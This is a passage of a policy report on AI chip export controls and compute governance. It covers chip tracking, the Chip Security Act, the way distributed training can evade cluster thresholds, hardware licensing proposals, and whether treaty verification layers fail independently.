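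National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a data center abroad needs authorization if it starts providing the restricted access after its chips are delivered. Operators already providing it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US.

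The evidence of compliance is mostly business records. Exporters are supposed to keep information on how a data center checks its customers and who owns those customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign. GPU attestation doesn't supply this information. Telemetry might help a little, for example by showing that a data center's GPUs were busy 90 percent of the time when it had reported customers for 40 percent of its capacity. But the operator controls both the customer records and the telemetry, so it could make them agree.

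The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. That history could help a company that challenged the rule in court.

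### Nvidia's November 2026 measures

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would apply these rules worldwide and urged Congress to authorize them in law. It also said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies specializing in AI) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will show which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

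That number is small compared with the estimate, cited by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The requirement also doesn't cover buyers other than neoclouds, such as distributors. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties would apply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

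Nvidia's strongest means of enforcement is probably its control over future sales. In an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. That incentive would have little effect on a shell company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear.

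Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that products are still where they should be. Inspectors do not need to examine every GPU. If a customer declares 10,000 GPUs but has secretly removed 500, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those GPUs has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the customer has removed only 50, the inspector needs a sample of just under 600 for the same chance.

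The inspector should also have each GPU sign a nonce during the visit, since smugglers are known to relabel chips. The inspector should give little warning of the visit, or the customer could borrow GPUs back for the day.

Relying on Nvidia for all this creates a conflict of interest, because it profits from the sales it is checking. Infobae (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company called the diversion found by authorities and the media insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. From indictments and press investigations alone, Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. A regulator could depend less on Nvidia by operating its own landmarks and choosing which sites to inspect.

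### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make voluntary tracking a legal requirement. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The original bill allowed 180 days, according to Transformer.

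The Chip Security Act defines the required mechanism broadly. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits or inventories. The mechanism must make it possible to verify illegal diversion reliably "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so the Act wouldn't necessarily lead to checks that use network delay to estimate a chip's location. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to prepare.

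The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. The bill does not provide for disabling those chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites wording that rules out kill switches and geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.

The Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but not yet law. The Senate had included a version in its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final House-Senate text on December 3. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, which Congress has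 passed every year for half a century.

The same day, the committee publicly questioned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang about the company's compliance with export controls. The House had scheduled closed sessions with Huang and Nvidia's head of legal affairs for December 1 and 2. After the public hearing, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence in a statement as new technology.

### The case for tracking and the objections

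Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues for the Act by saying that the US doesn't know where its most important chips go. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that data center operators already monitor each GPU's power and temperature, which can reveal more about their business than a rough location. It also says companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

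The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In an earlier letter, the SIA and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

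Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that tracking is feasible when the operator is honest. Tracking can still fairly be called untested against a dishonest operator, since nobody has published a trial in which a well-funded owner tried to deceive the system.

Other critics worry about competition. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress, compares the Act to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, which led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That growth came before any tracking law, so it is better evidence of the effects of existing controls and Chinese demand than of the effects of tracking. The satellite comparison is still relevant if buyers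 in other countries distrust chips that report to an American company.

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Checking location by timing a chip's replies doesn't require remote control of the chip, so a chip can support location checks without having a backdoor. But Nvidia's firmware is closed, so neither the regulator nor anyone else outside the company can confirm the denial.

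R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that putting the Act in the defense bill has limited debate, and that the Act would give attackers a new target. A central record of where hundreds of thousands of GPUs are, and how busy they are, would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. A breach would expose less if the service stored only the time and result of each location check than if it also collected telemetry.

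### CSET's comparison of costs

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a comparison of ways to check a chip's location. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the results to Tavenner. The three co-authors assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were each verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed network replies met all four criteria.

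The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what network checks and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than network checks in any scenario. Feldgoise still called the limitations of network checks serious and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

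Running so many scenarios helps when costs or smuggling rates are uncertain, but it helps less if they all share a wrong assumption. Cheap, widespread extraction of GPU keys would expose such an error unless the scenarios allowed for it. Feldgoise also said that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter, so the comparison is more about detection than prevention.

Inventory software failed CSET's test for security, but Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as accepting either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Fleet Intelligence could fall into either category. If it located GPUs through timed replies signed by the GPUs themselves, it would resemble the method CSET preferred. If it relied on the agent's unsigned reports, it would resemble the software CSET rejected, but the Commerce Department could still decide that it satisfied the law.

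### How the checks support one another

| Check | What it can show | Main gap | What could cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's signed report | Which GPU key answered, and which firmware the GPU runs | Location | Timed replies |
| Timed reply | The key was within a certain distance | A copied key, or a GPU that doesn't answer | Physical inspection |
| Agent on the host | How the operator says its GPUs are working | False readings | An independent electricity meter |
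| Physical inspection | The GPU was there that day | Removal after the visit | Timed replies between visits |

The smuggler in the CNAS account, who moved 2,400 chips out of Malaysia after an inspection, exploited the gap in the last row. If regular timed replies had also been required, all 2,400 chips would have stopped replying or started replying too slowly soon after they left. To hide this, the smuggler would have had to extract the key from every chip, each a separate attack on hardware, and use the copied keys to keep sending replies from Malaysia. A second inspection would still have found the GPUs missing, so the smuggler would also have had to keep inspectors away.

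IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a chip that is switched off can't answer, so timed replies can't track it through shipping and storage. If a smuggler takes chips before anyone installs the agent, those chips never appear in Fleet Intelligence. A central registry of chips, which IAPS also recommends, would help if the manufacturer recorded every serial number at sale and somebody followed up on each chip that failed to report by a deadline. The deadline would have to allow for slow construction and chips kept as spares, and a smuggler could use that time.

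Detection may also come too late to recover the chips. If the verifier checks each GPU weekly and an inspector needs two weeks to arrive, a smuggler has up to three weeks to get the chips across a border and close the shell company. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. Smuggled chips might then lose both their license and their value, but the scheme would need new hardware protections because Fleet Intelligence can only monitor chips.

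## Why a limit on each chip does not limit a cluster

A regulator that knew the location of every licensed GPU would still not know which ones were working together. It would need to know this because the main legal thresholds apply to whole models. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also lists California's SB 53, which applies above 10²⁶, and a proposed treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴. No single chip comes close to these totals, so enforcing them through hardware requires combining information from many chips.

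### Limits that add up and limits that don't

Computing work is easy to combine because it adds up. If each of *n* chips has a license for a fixed number of operations, a₁, a₂ and so on, the total work C that they can do is limited to

C ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

This holds only if the list includes every chip and nobody can copy an allowance. A chip missing from the list adds work that the sum leaves out. If an owner copies one license onto ten chips, they can do ten times the work that the regulator counted.

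Even a correct total doesn't set a limit for any particular model. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations through allowances alone, the regulator would have to keep the sum of all allowances below 10²⁶. That leaves less than 10²⁰ operations per chip, which a chip would use up in less than three days. If the regulator allowed every chip 90 days of normal work, the allowances would add up to about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 31 such runs.

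A cluster's size, wiring and purpose can't be worked out by adding up facts about individual chips, because they depend on how the chips relate to one another. A chip in a training run multiplies matrices and exchanges results with its neighbors, and it does much the same in a cluster of 16 chips as in one of 32,000. Limiting how many neighbors each chip has does little to limit the cluster's size, because chips can be connected in a ring of any length, where each has only two neighbors but data can still reach every chip. A chip's own records also can't show whether it is working on a small research model or on part of a much larger one.

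Regulators have therefore defined clusters by their total speed and their network. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on clusters that had fast connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. Ansari gives the network threshold as 100 gigabits per second, while Rahman gives 300 for both the order and the rule proposed to implement it. Both definitions assume that a developer needs fast connections among all the chips in a training run.

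### Thirty-three compliant sites

A run of 10²⁶ operations shows what happens when that assumption fails. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at its 16-bit peak, so a useful rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ means that training uses about 40 percent of the peak. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,150 chips.

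Suppose the law requires approval for any site with 1,000 chips or more. The developer could divide the chips among 33 sites, with about 974 at each. No site would need approval, and together they would supply the same 10²⁶ operations. Four such sites would reach the EU's threshold. The proposed treaty that Rahman examines would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100s, so the developer would have to split the 10²⁶ run across about 2,010 sites to avoid registration. These counts assume that splitting the run does not reduce efficiency.

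All 33 sites could send genuine reports from genuine chips running approved firmware at their declared locations. The regulator would still be wrong to infer from these true reports that nobody was training a model above the threshold.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a developer who divides one training run among several cloud providers to stay below a reporting limit. It calls this compute structuring, and the tactic resembles splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Ansari cites a calculation by the US research institute RAND that someone could present the training of the model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. A provider that sees only its own customers can't count the jobs run elsewhere. Rahman notes that even if a regulator found one of the sites, it might not be able to prove that the site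 belonged to a larger run.

### The cost of slow connections

Connections between sites are usually slower than connections between chips in the same building. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips each train a copy of the model on different data and average their adjustments after every step. Data centers use connections of 400 gigabits per second or more for this.

Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting each copy of the model train alone for many steps before averaging. The best-known family of methods, DiLoCo, dates from 2023. A 2025 version sends the model's adjustments in parts while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, can combine different types of chip in one run and continue when some chips fail.

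Compression reduces the traffic further. The adjustments for a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 400 gigabytes. Sending them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost nine hours uncompressed, but less than four minutes with 150-fold compression. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, averaged its copies only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

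The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found trained Covenant-72B (2026), a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Its machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so the connections hardly slowed them down. But the run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations in the example.

To estimate what would happen in larger runs, Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator. Its main equation is

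C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the work that the chips do. C_local is the work that a single ordinary cluster would need to make the same progress. The useful share, η, is the product of the fractions left after several losses. Averaging less often loses 2 to 10 percent of the useful work, and compression loses about 1 percent. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have trained on different data, which can leave between 15 and 90 percent of the useful work. This loss shrinks with model size and grows with the number of copies.

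Applying Rahman's estimates of η to the 33-site example gives a rough idea of the delay:

| Useful share | Where the share comes from | Time for the 33 sites | Sites needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No loss | 90 days | 33 |
| 80% | Rahman's case with 2 sites | 113 days | 41 |
| 37% | Rahman's case with 34 sites | 243 days | 87 |
| 15% | Rahman's case with 625 sites | 600 days | 215 |

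The last column is optimistic for the developer, because adding sites usually lowers the useful share.

The 34-site case is the closest match, and it is consistent with Rahman's finding that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much over 100-megabit connections as in one place. But it assumes sites of 16 H100s or their equivalent and runs of up to two years. A site with 974 chips could hold a much larger model, which would lose less from averaging, and its owner could easily afford a faster connection. Rahman also cites a 2025 study that found that joining 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fiber is technically feasible. So 243 days is probably an overestimate for sites of nearly 1,000 chips.

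The simulator could also be too optimistic. Rahman based its main loss factors on experiments with no more than 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough text to train on without repeating any. Rahman considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ less robust than the conclusion that such runs can cross legal thresholds.

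Small sites also have limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. For a run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 4,706 sites of 16 chips, Rahman estimates that the model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The run would break the law but produce a much weaker model than the threshold implies. A cap of 1,000 chips per site would do little to weaken the model in this way, because each site would have plenty of memory.

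Rahman recommends that regulators also cap the memory at each unregistered site at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough and that, if it isn't, regulators could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. It warns that a lower limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A limit of 16 chips would apply to anyone with three ordinary eight-GPU servers.

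### RAND's fixed set

A 2024 RAND proposal called the fixed set would build the limit into the connections between chips. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorize each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others in the pod. Communication with anything outside the pod would be much slower. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a hardware root of trust could protect these permissions, and that chips could shut down if they detected changed firmware or an extra chip.

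The added component is a list of the chips in each pod. Each list gives a reliable chip count for its own pod but no information about the other 32, so the regulator would also need a register of pods and their owners. If every chip has a unique identity and can belong to only one pod, the regulator won't count any chip twice.

Whether the fixed set could stop the 33-site run depends on how slow the outside connection is. Ansari describes a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, which the US Commerce Department raised in a request for comment. That is 80 times the speed of the home connection in Rahman's scenario. A pod of 974 chips works about 61 times as fast as a 16-chip site, so it would need to exchange data more often, but the faster connection would more than make up for this. The compressed adjustments for the 200-billion-parameter model would take under three seconds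 to send.

A much lower limit would make large training runs far more expensive. Rahman estimates that reducing the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But 10 megabits per second is 800 times slower than the limit in the request for comment, and it could interfere with ordinary work such as loading data or serving customers. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate ones.

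Repairs are another difficulty. Rahman cites Meta's figure of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the run in the example would have about 1,400 failures in 90 days. Not all of them would require a new chip, but someone would have to authorize each replacement chip to join the pod.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which would make repairs easier. Each chip would check the identity of any chip it connects to and refuse connections above a limit that a regulator could change. On its own, this wouldn't prevent a long ring of chips, so they suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and limiting who gets the keys. Whoever issued the keys would then know which chips across the whole cluster could communicate, information that no single chip has.

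None of this would affect existing chips. The H100 can exchange data quickly within a pod but has no built-in limit on communication outside it.

### Offline licensing with metered allowances

Offline licensing would require each chip to have a license for a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip tracks the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, the chip drops to 1 percent of normal performance. At that speed, the 32,150 chips would need almost 25 years to finish the run. Petrie's embedded off-switches are a stricter version, in which the chip stops working.

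O'Gara and colleagues explain how to prevent an owner from using a license twice. Each license names one chip, so other chips reject it. It also carries a higher number than the previous license, and the chip rejects any license with a lower number. These checks satisfy the second condition for adding up allowances, as long as nobody can alter the chip's identity or its record of the last license.

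The meter also needs careful design. O'Gara and colleagues mention clock cycles as a measure that is fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. But an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its 16-bit peak. If a regulator assumed 16-bit arithmetic, an allowance of 90 days' worth of clock cycles could permit up to twice as many operations as the regulator expected.

The licensing authority's ledger shows how much work each chip and each registered owner may do, however slow the connections between chips, but not which model that work contributes to. An owner whose licenses add up to 3 × 10²⁶ might be serving a popular chatbot or training three models above the threshold. If 33 companies each had licenses for 3 × 10²⁴, the ledger wouldn't show whether they were working together. The authority could ask for an explanation before issuing large allowances, but it would then rely on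 the applicant's answer.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could enable offline licensing within a year on existing chips with certain common security features. CNAS proposed early versions for chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. An exporter could install the update before shipping the chips, but an owner who already has them may refuse it.

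### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, is meant to link the work on each chip to a particular model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor that can access all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign claims.

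The guarantee processors can authenticate messages to one another and combine their records into a claim about the whole training run, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". The claim need not reveal the exact figure. Every device that contributes to the model has to pass on a record of its work, but no single chip has to observe the whole cluster.

When devices pass on totals, the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 100 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each does another 50 units and passes the result to D with a total of 150. If D adds the two totals, it gets 300, although the chips have done only 200 units of work. If each record identified the device and the work it did, D could detect that A's 100 units appear twice and count them once. Ansari lists protection against double counting among the design's features.

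This approach could detect the 33-site run even if the sites exchanged data only once a day, because each exchange would carry its records. It doesn't require limiting connection speeds, but the devices must identify which data belong to which model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that decentralized training would make such claims about workloads harder to establish.

The main gap is old chips, because if one sends a partly trained model to a flexHEG device, the guarantee processor has no record of how much computation went into it. A regulator could require devices to reject models without records, but the processor would first have to distinguish a model from other data, and an owner trying to evade the rule would have a reason to disguise the model. Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG could show that nobody had trained a model above a threshold on a particular set of devices, but this would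 not cover training on chips outside the set.

The design allows strong control over the devices it covers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months, which would also let regulators change the rules. They are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance drops when all of a chip's traffic passes through another processor.

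### How much partial coverage would help

Supporters can reply that these mechanisms don't have to cover every chip. If the developer can use only chips without the new controls, and must spread them over many sites, the run becomes slower and more expensive.

The numbers partly support this. At Rahman's prices, an H100 with its share of the servers and networking costs about $50,000, so the original 32,150 chips cost $1.6 billion. If only 37 percent of the work is useful, finishing in 90 days takes about 87,000 chips, which cost $4.4 billion. The extra sites also increase the risk of discovery. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of being found, the regulator's chance of finding at least one would rise from 28 percent with 33 sites to 58 percent with 87.

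The alternative is to keep the original chips and accept a delay of about five months. How much that matters depends on how quickly AI is advancing, because a long run may finish after a later one that started with better methods and hardware. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the annual growth in hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months, so a 243-day run would make little sense. But Rahman estimates that T would rise to 740 days under a treaty that greatly slowed progress. A successful treaty would therefore weaken one of its own deterrents, because a developer who broke the rules would lose less by waiting.

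Partial coverage would still stop many smaller groups. With 3,000 uncovered chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 965 days even without loss from slow connections. Partial coverage might not stop a state, because the 87,000 chips needed to finish in 90 days are only 13 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025.

A developer could also use old chips to add to a declared run. If covered chips performed 9 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,215 old ones could perform the remaining 10²⁵ in 90 days, and the official total would stay below the threshold. Rahman points out that newer training methods make it easier to mix chips this way. A regulator could allow for this by lowering the limit for covered chips, but it would need a reasonable estimate of how many uncovered chips the developer had.

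Coverage should improve slowly as owners replace old chips. CNAS estimates that chip makers would need at least 18 months to develop on-chip controls, and Ansari cites a further four years for them to spread widely, which makes at least five and a half years in all. By the figures Rahman uses, the computing needed to train a model of a given quality is falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five and a half years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only about 2.4 × 10²³. Fewer than 80 of the chips in the example could then train it in 90 days at a single site, far below the 1,000-chip cap.

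## Whether several verification layers fail independently

Chip controls that miss old hardware or small sites could still be useful if another kind of check caught what they missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), contains a detailed plan for combining such checks. It describes six "largely independent" ways to verify a treaty, even against states determined to hide violations. The paper drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been peer reviewed.

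They call each of these ways a verification layer, meaning a set of similar mechanisms that could check compliance with the whole treaty without the other layers. The term doesn't refer to a level of hardware such as the chip or the rack.

The plan covers only the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The owner of a large cluster declares the cluster and what it has been used for, and a verifier checks whether the declarations are true and complete.

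### What each layer checks

Three of the layers are technical. On-chip security features let the chips record their own work. Secure boot keeps approved system software in place, and that software signs a log of what ran. Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw. The other three layers rely mainly on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies, which can also intercept communications.

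Each layer has to meet four subgoals. The technical layers need a different mechanism for most of them:

| Subgoal | On-chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips did the work that the owner declared | Signed records of each job | Sampled traffic compared with the declaration | Trusted chips rerun random parts of the job |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Tests on the owner's chips | Tests on separate trusted chips | Tests on separate trusted chips |
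| Known clusters do no undeclared work | A secure count of the signed records | Sampled traffic compared with the declaration | Power use compared with the declared work |
| No hidden clusters exist | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Tracking of chips from factory to disposal | Tamper-proof servers that refuse forbidden work |

In the last row, taps and sensors could swap methods. A personnel layer needs only one mechanism for all four subgoals, because an employee or an intelligence source could reveal any kind of violation.

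Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a violator has to get past only one. Five excellent checks on declared clusters wouldn't help against a hidden cluster. A state might also combine small violations of several subgoals into a large violation, so the verifier could set the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

Network taps would be easiest to install between servers, where data moves at around 100 gigabytes per second. Traffic between the chips inside a server is about ten times faster, and tapping it would mean redesigning proprietary parts such as Nvidia's NVLink. Even the slower traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a sample. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

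Taps also conflict with the on-chip layer, because they need readable traffic and that layer may use confidential computing, which encrypts it. The owner would have to share keys under supervision or leave confidential computing off most of the time.

Analog sensors give only indirect evidence of how much work the chips did. A chip may run at anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the job and the software. One method is to count the hours that the chips were active and calculate how many of them the declared work explains:

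hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed share of peak)

Suppose an owner declares 10²⁵ operations on H100s, while the meters record 10 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak, the declared work would take about 7 million chip-hours, leaving 3 million unexplained. At 28 percent, it would take all 10 million. A verifier that assumes 40 percent might accuse an honest owner whose software is slow, while one that assumes 28 percent might miss an efficient owner's secret use of 3 million chip-hours, enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest owners make their software more efficient, which would narrow the gap between the two rates.

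The sensors can't show whether the declared work is genuine, so trusted chips would rerun random parts of it. An owner might design data or code that makes a false record look reproducible. Requiring a random order for the training data would block some of these tricks, but researchers have tested such defenses only in limited experiments.

Whistleblower programs need less technology. The owner would regularly send employees to an office that the verifier controls, so that going there would not attract suspicion. Employees could compare the owner's declarations with what they know from their own work.

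### The case for independence

The best argument that the layers fail independently is that they collect evidence in different ways. The on-chip layer gives the most direct view of code and data, but the verifier has to trust the chips it is checking. Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because the verifier can obtain them from suppliers it trusts, keep their design simple and attach them to existing chips. Personnel layers don't need complex new hardware, and a flaw in a GPU's firmware wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting a secret training run.

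An attack on one layer may also make another layer more likely to work, because the people involved in the attack might talk. To defeat the on-chip layer, a state might need people to find a hardware flaw, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into production. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed had worked in chip manufacturing and said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design. If each accomplice had a 1 percent chance of talking, independently of the others, the chance that all stayed silent would be 61 percent for 50 accomplices and 13 percent for 200.

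If violations always needed many accomplices, the layers together could detect them more reliably than independent layers would. But a state can choose loyal people, watch them and tell each of them very little, and a few skilled people can exploit some software flaws. The paper acknowledges that a small, vetted group could defeat the personnel layers, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers a large project needs. For now, large AI projects involve many people. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 to GPT-4.

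A layer that could verify compliance alone doesn't necessarily fail independently of the others. Baker and colleagues support their claim by outlining a plausible defense against every way they identified of evading the layers. This is a good reason to think each layer could work, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often several would fail together.

They also warn that the technical layers "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on the research and infrastructure they list. As of early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of those research problems. A treaty signed before that work is done would depend mainly on the three personnel layers.

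### Dependencies that the layers share

The plan's descriptions of each layer allow a rough test of whether the layers fail independently. The ratings below are judgments about how much each layer relies on something whose failure could affect several layers at once.

| Shared dependency | On-chip | Taps | Sensors | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | High | Some | Some | Low | Low | Low |
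| Certificate authority | High | Some | Some | Low | Low | Low |
| Verifier's software | High | High | High | Some | Low | Low |
| Trusted analysis cluster | Some | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Site access | Some | High | High | Some | Some | Low |
| Owner's staff | Some | Some | Some | High | High | Some |

Even taps and sensors depend on the chip supplier, because the verifier has to know how the owner's chips behave. A supplier that cooperates with the owner could understate a chip's peak speed, making the declared work seem to need more hours than it did. Rerunning a job exactly may also require the same model of chip, which could contain a backdoor. The verifier could inspect sample chips under a microscope or have the owner convert the code to run on different chips, but both take time and skill.

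Taps and sensors may sign their readings, as the chips sign their records, to stop the owner from replacing them. If one certificate authority vouched for all these devices, a theft like those at MSI or Keystone could undermine all three technical layers.

Taps and sensors both send their data for analysis to trusted clusters, which are small groups of computers that both sides help to secure. The plan describes only one off-chip way to test whether declared models obey the rules, so the two layers appear to share that test. An error in the test software could make a forbidden model pass in both layers.

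A state that expels inspectors could disable taps and sensors and block interviews on the same day, but the verifier would at least know. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear verification can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Quiet interference is harder to deal with. For example, a state could admit inspectors to every room except one that doesn't appear on the building's plans.

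Whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence sources all depend on roughly the same employees. If a state limits knowledge of a secret project to 30 loyal people, all three have to learn the truth from those 30. Intelligence agencies also have other methods, such as intercepting messages, so intelligence gathering is probably the least dependent on the other layers.

All three technical layers also depend on detecting AI chips, so training spread across thousands of consumer devices could escape all of them. Whistleblowers might still reveal it, because it would probably require many people.

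The plan's appendix on full-stack security, which covers everything from the hardware to the verifier's own programs, shows how much work it would take to trust even one technical layer. At each level, someone has to disclose the design, confirm that the product matches it, test it for flaws and deal with any they find. To check that chips match their design, engineers can strip a random sample layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines, which makes a thorough audit more realistic.

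A chip's designer normally holds the key that approves its firmware, so a verifier that doesn't trust the designer would have to revoke that authority and replace it. The verifier also couldn't accept the designer's reference values. The appendix suggests that the two sides create their own by simulating a correct startup on a machine that protects both sides' secrets.

The appendix describes many of these difficulties as "shared challenges, which may be amenable to shared solutions." Shared solutions would save money and allow more thorough audits. But if the on-chip layer, the taps and the trusted clusters all used the same hypervisor, one flaw that the auditors missed would weaken all three.

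### The arithmetic of common causes

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a shared cause reduces the benefit of backups. Let *q* be the chance that any one layer fails, and β (beta) the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting every layer. The chance that all *n* layers fail together is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

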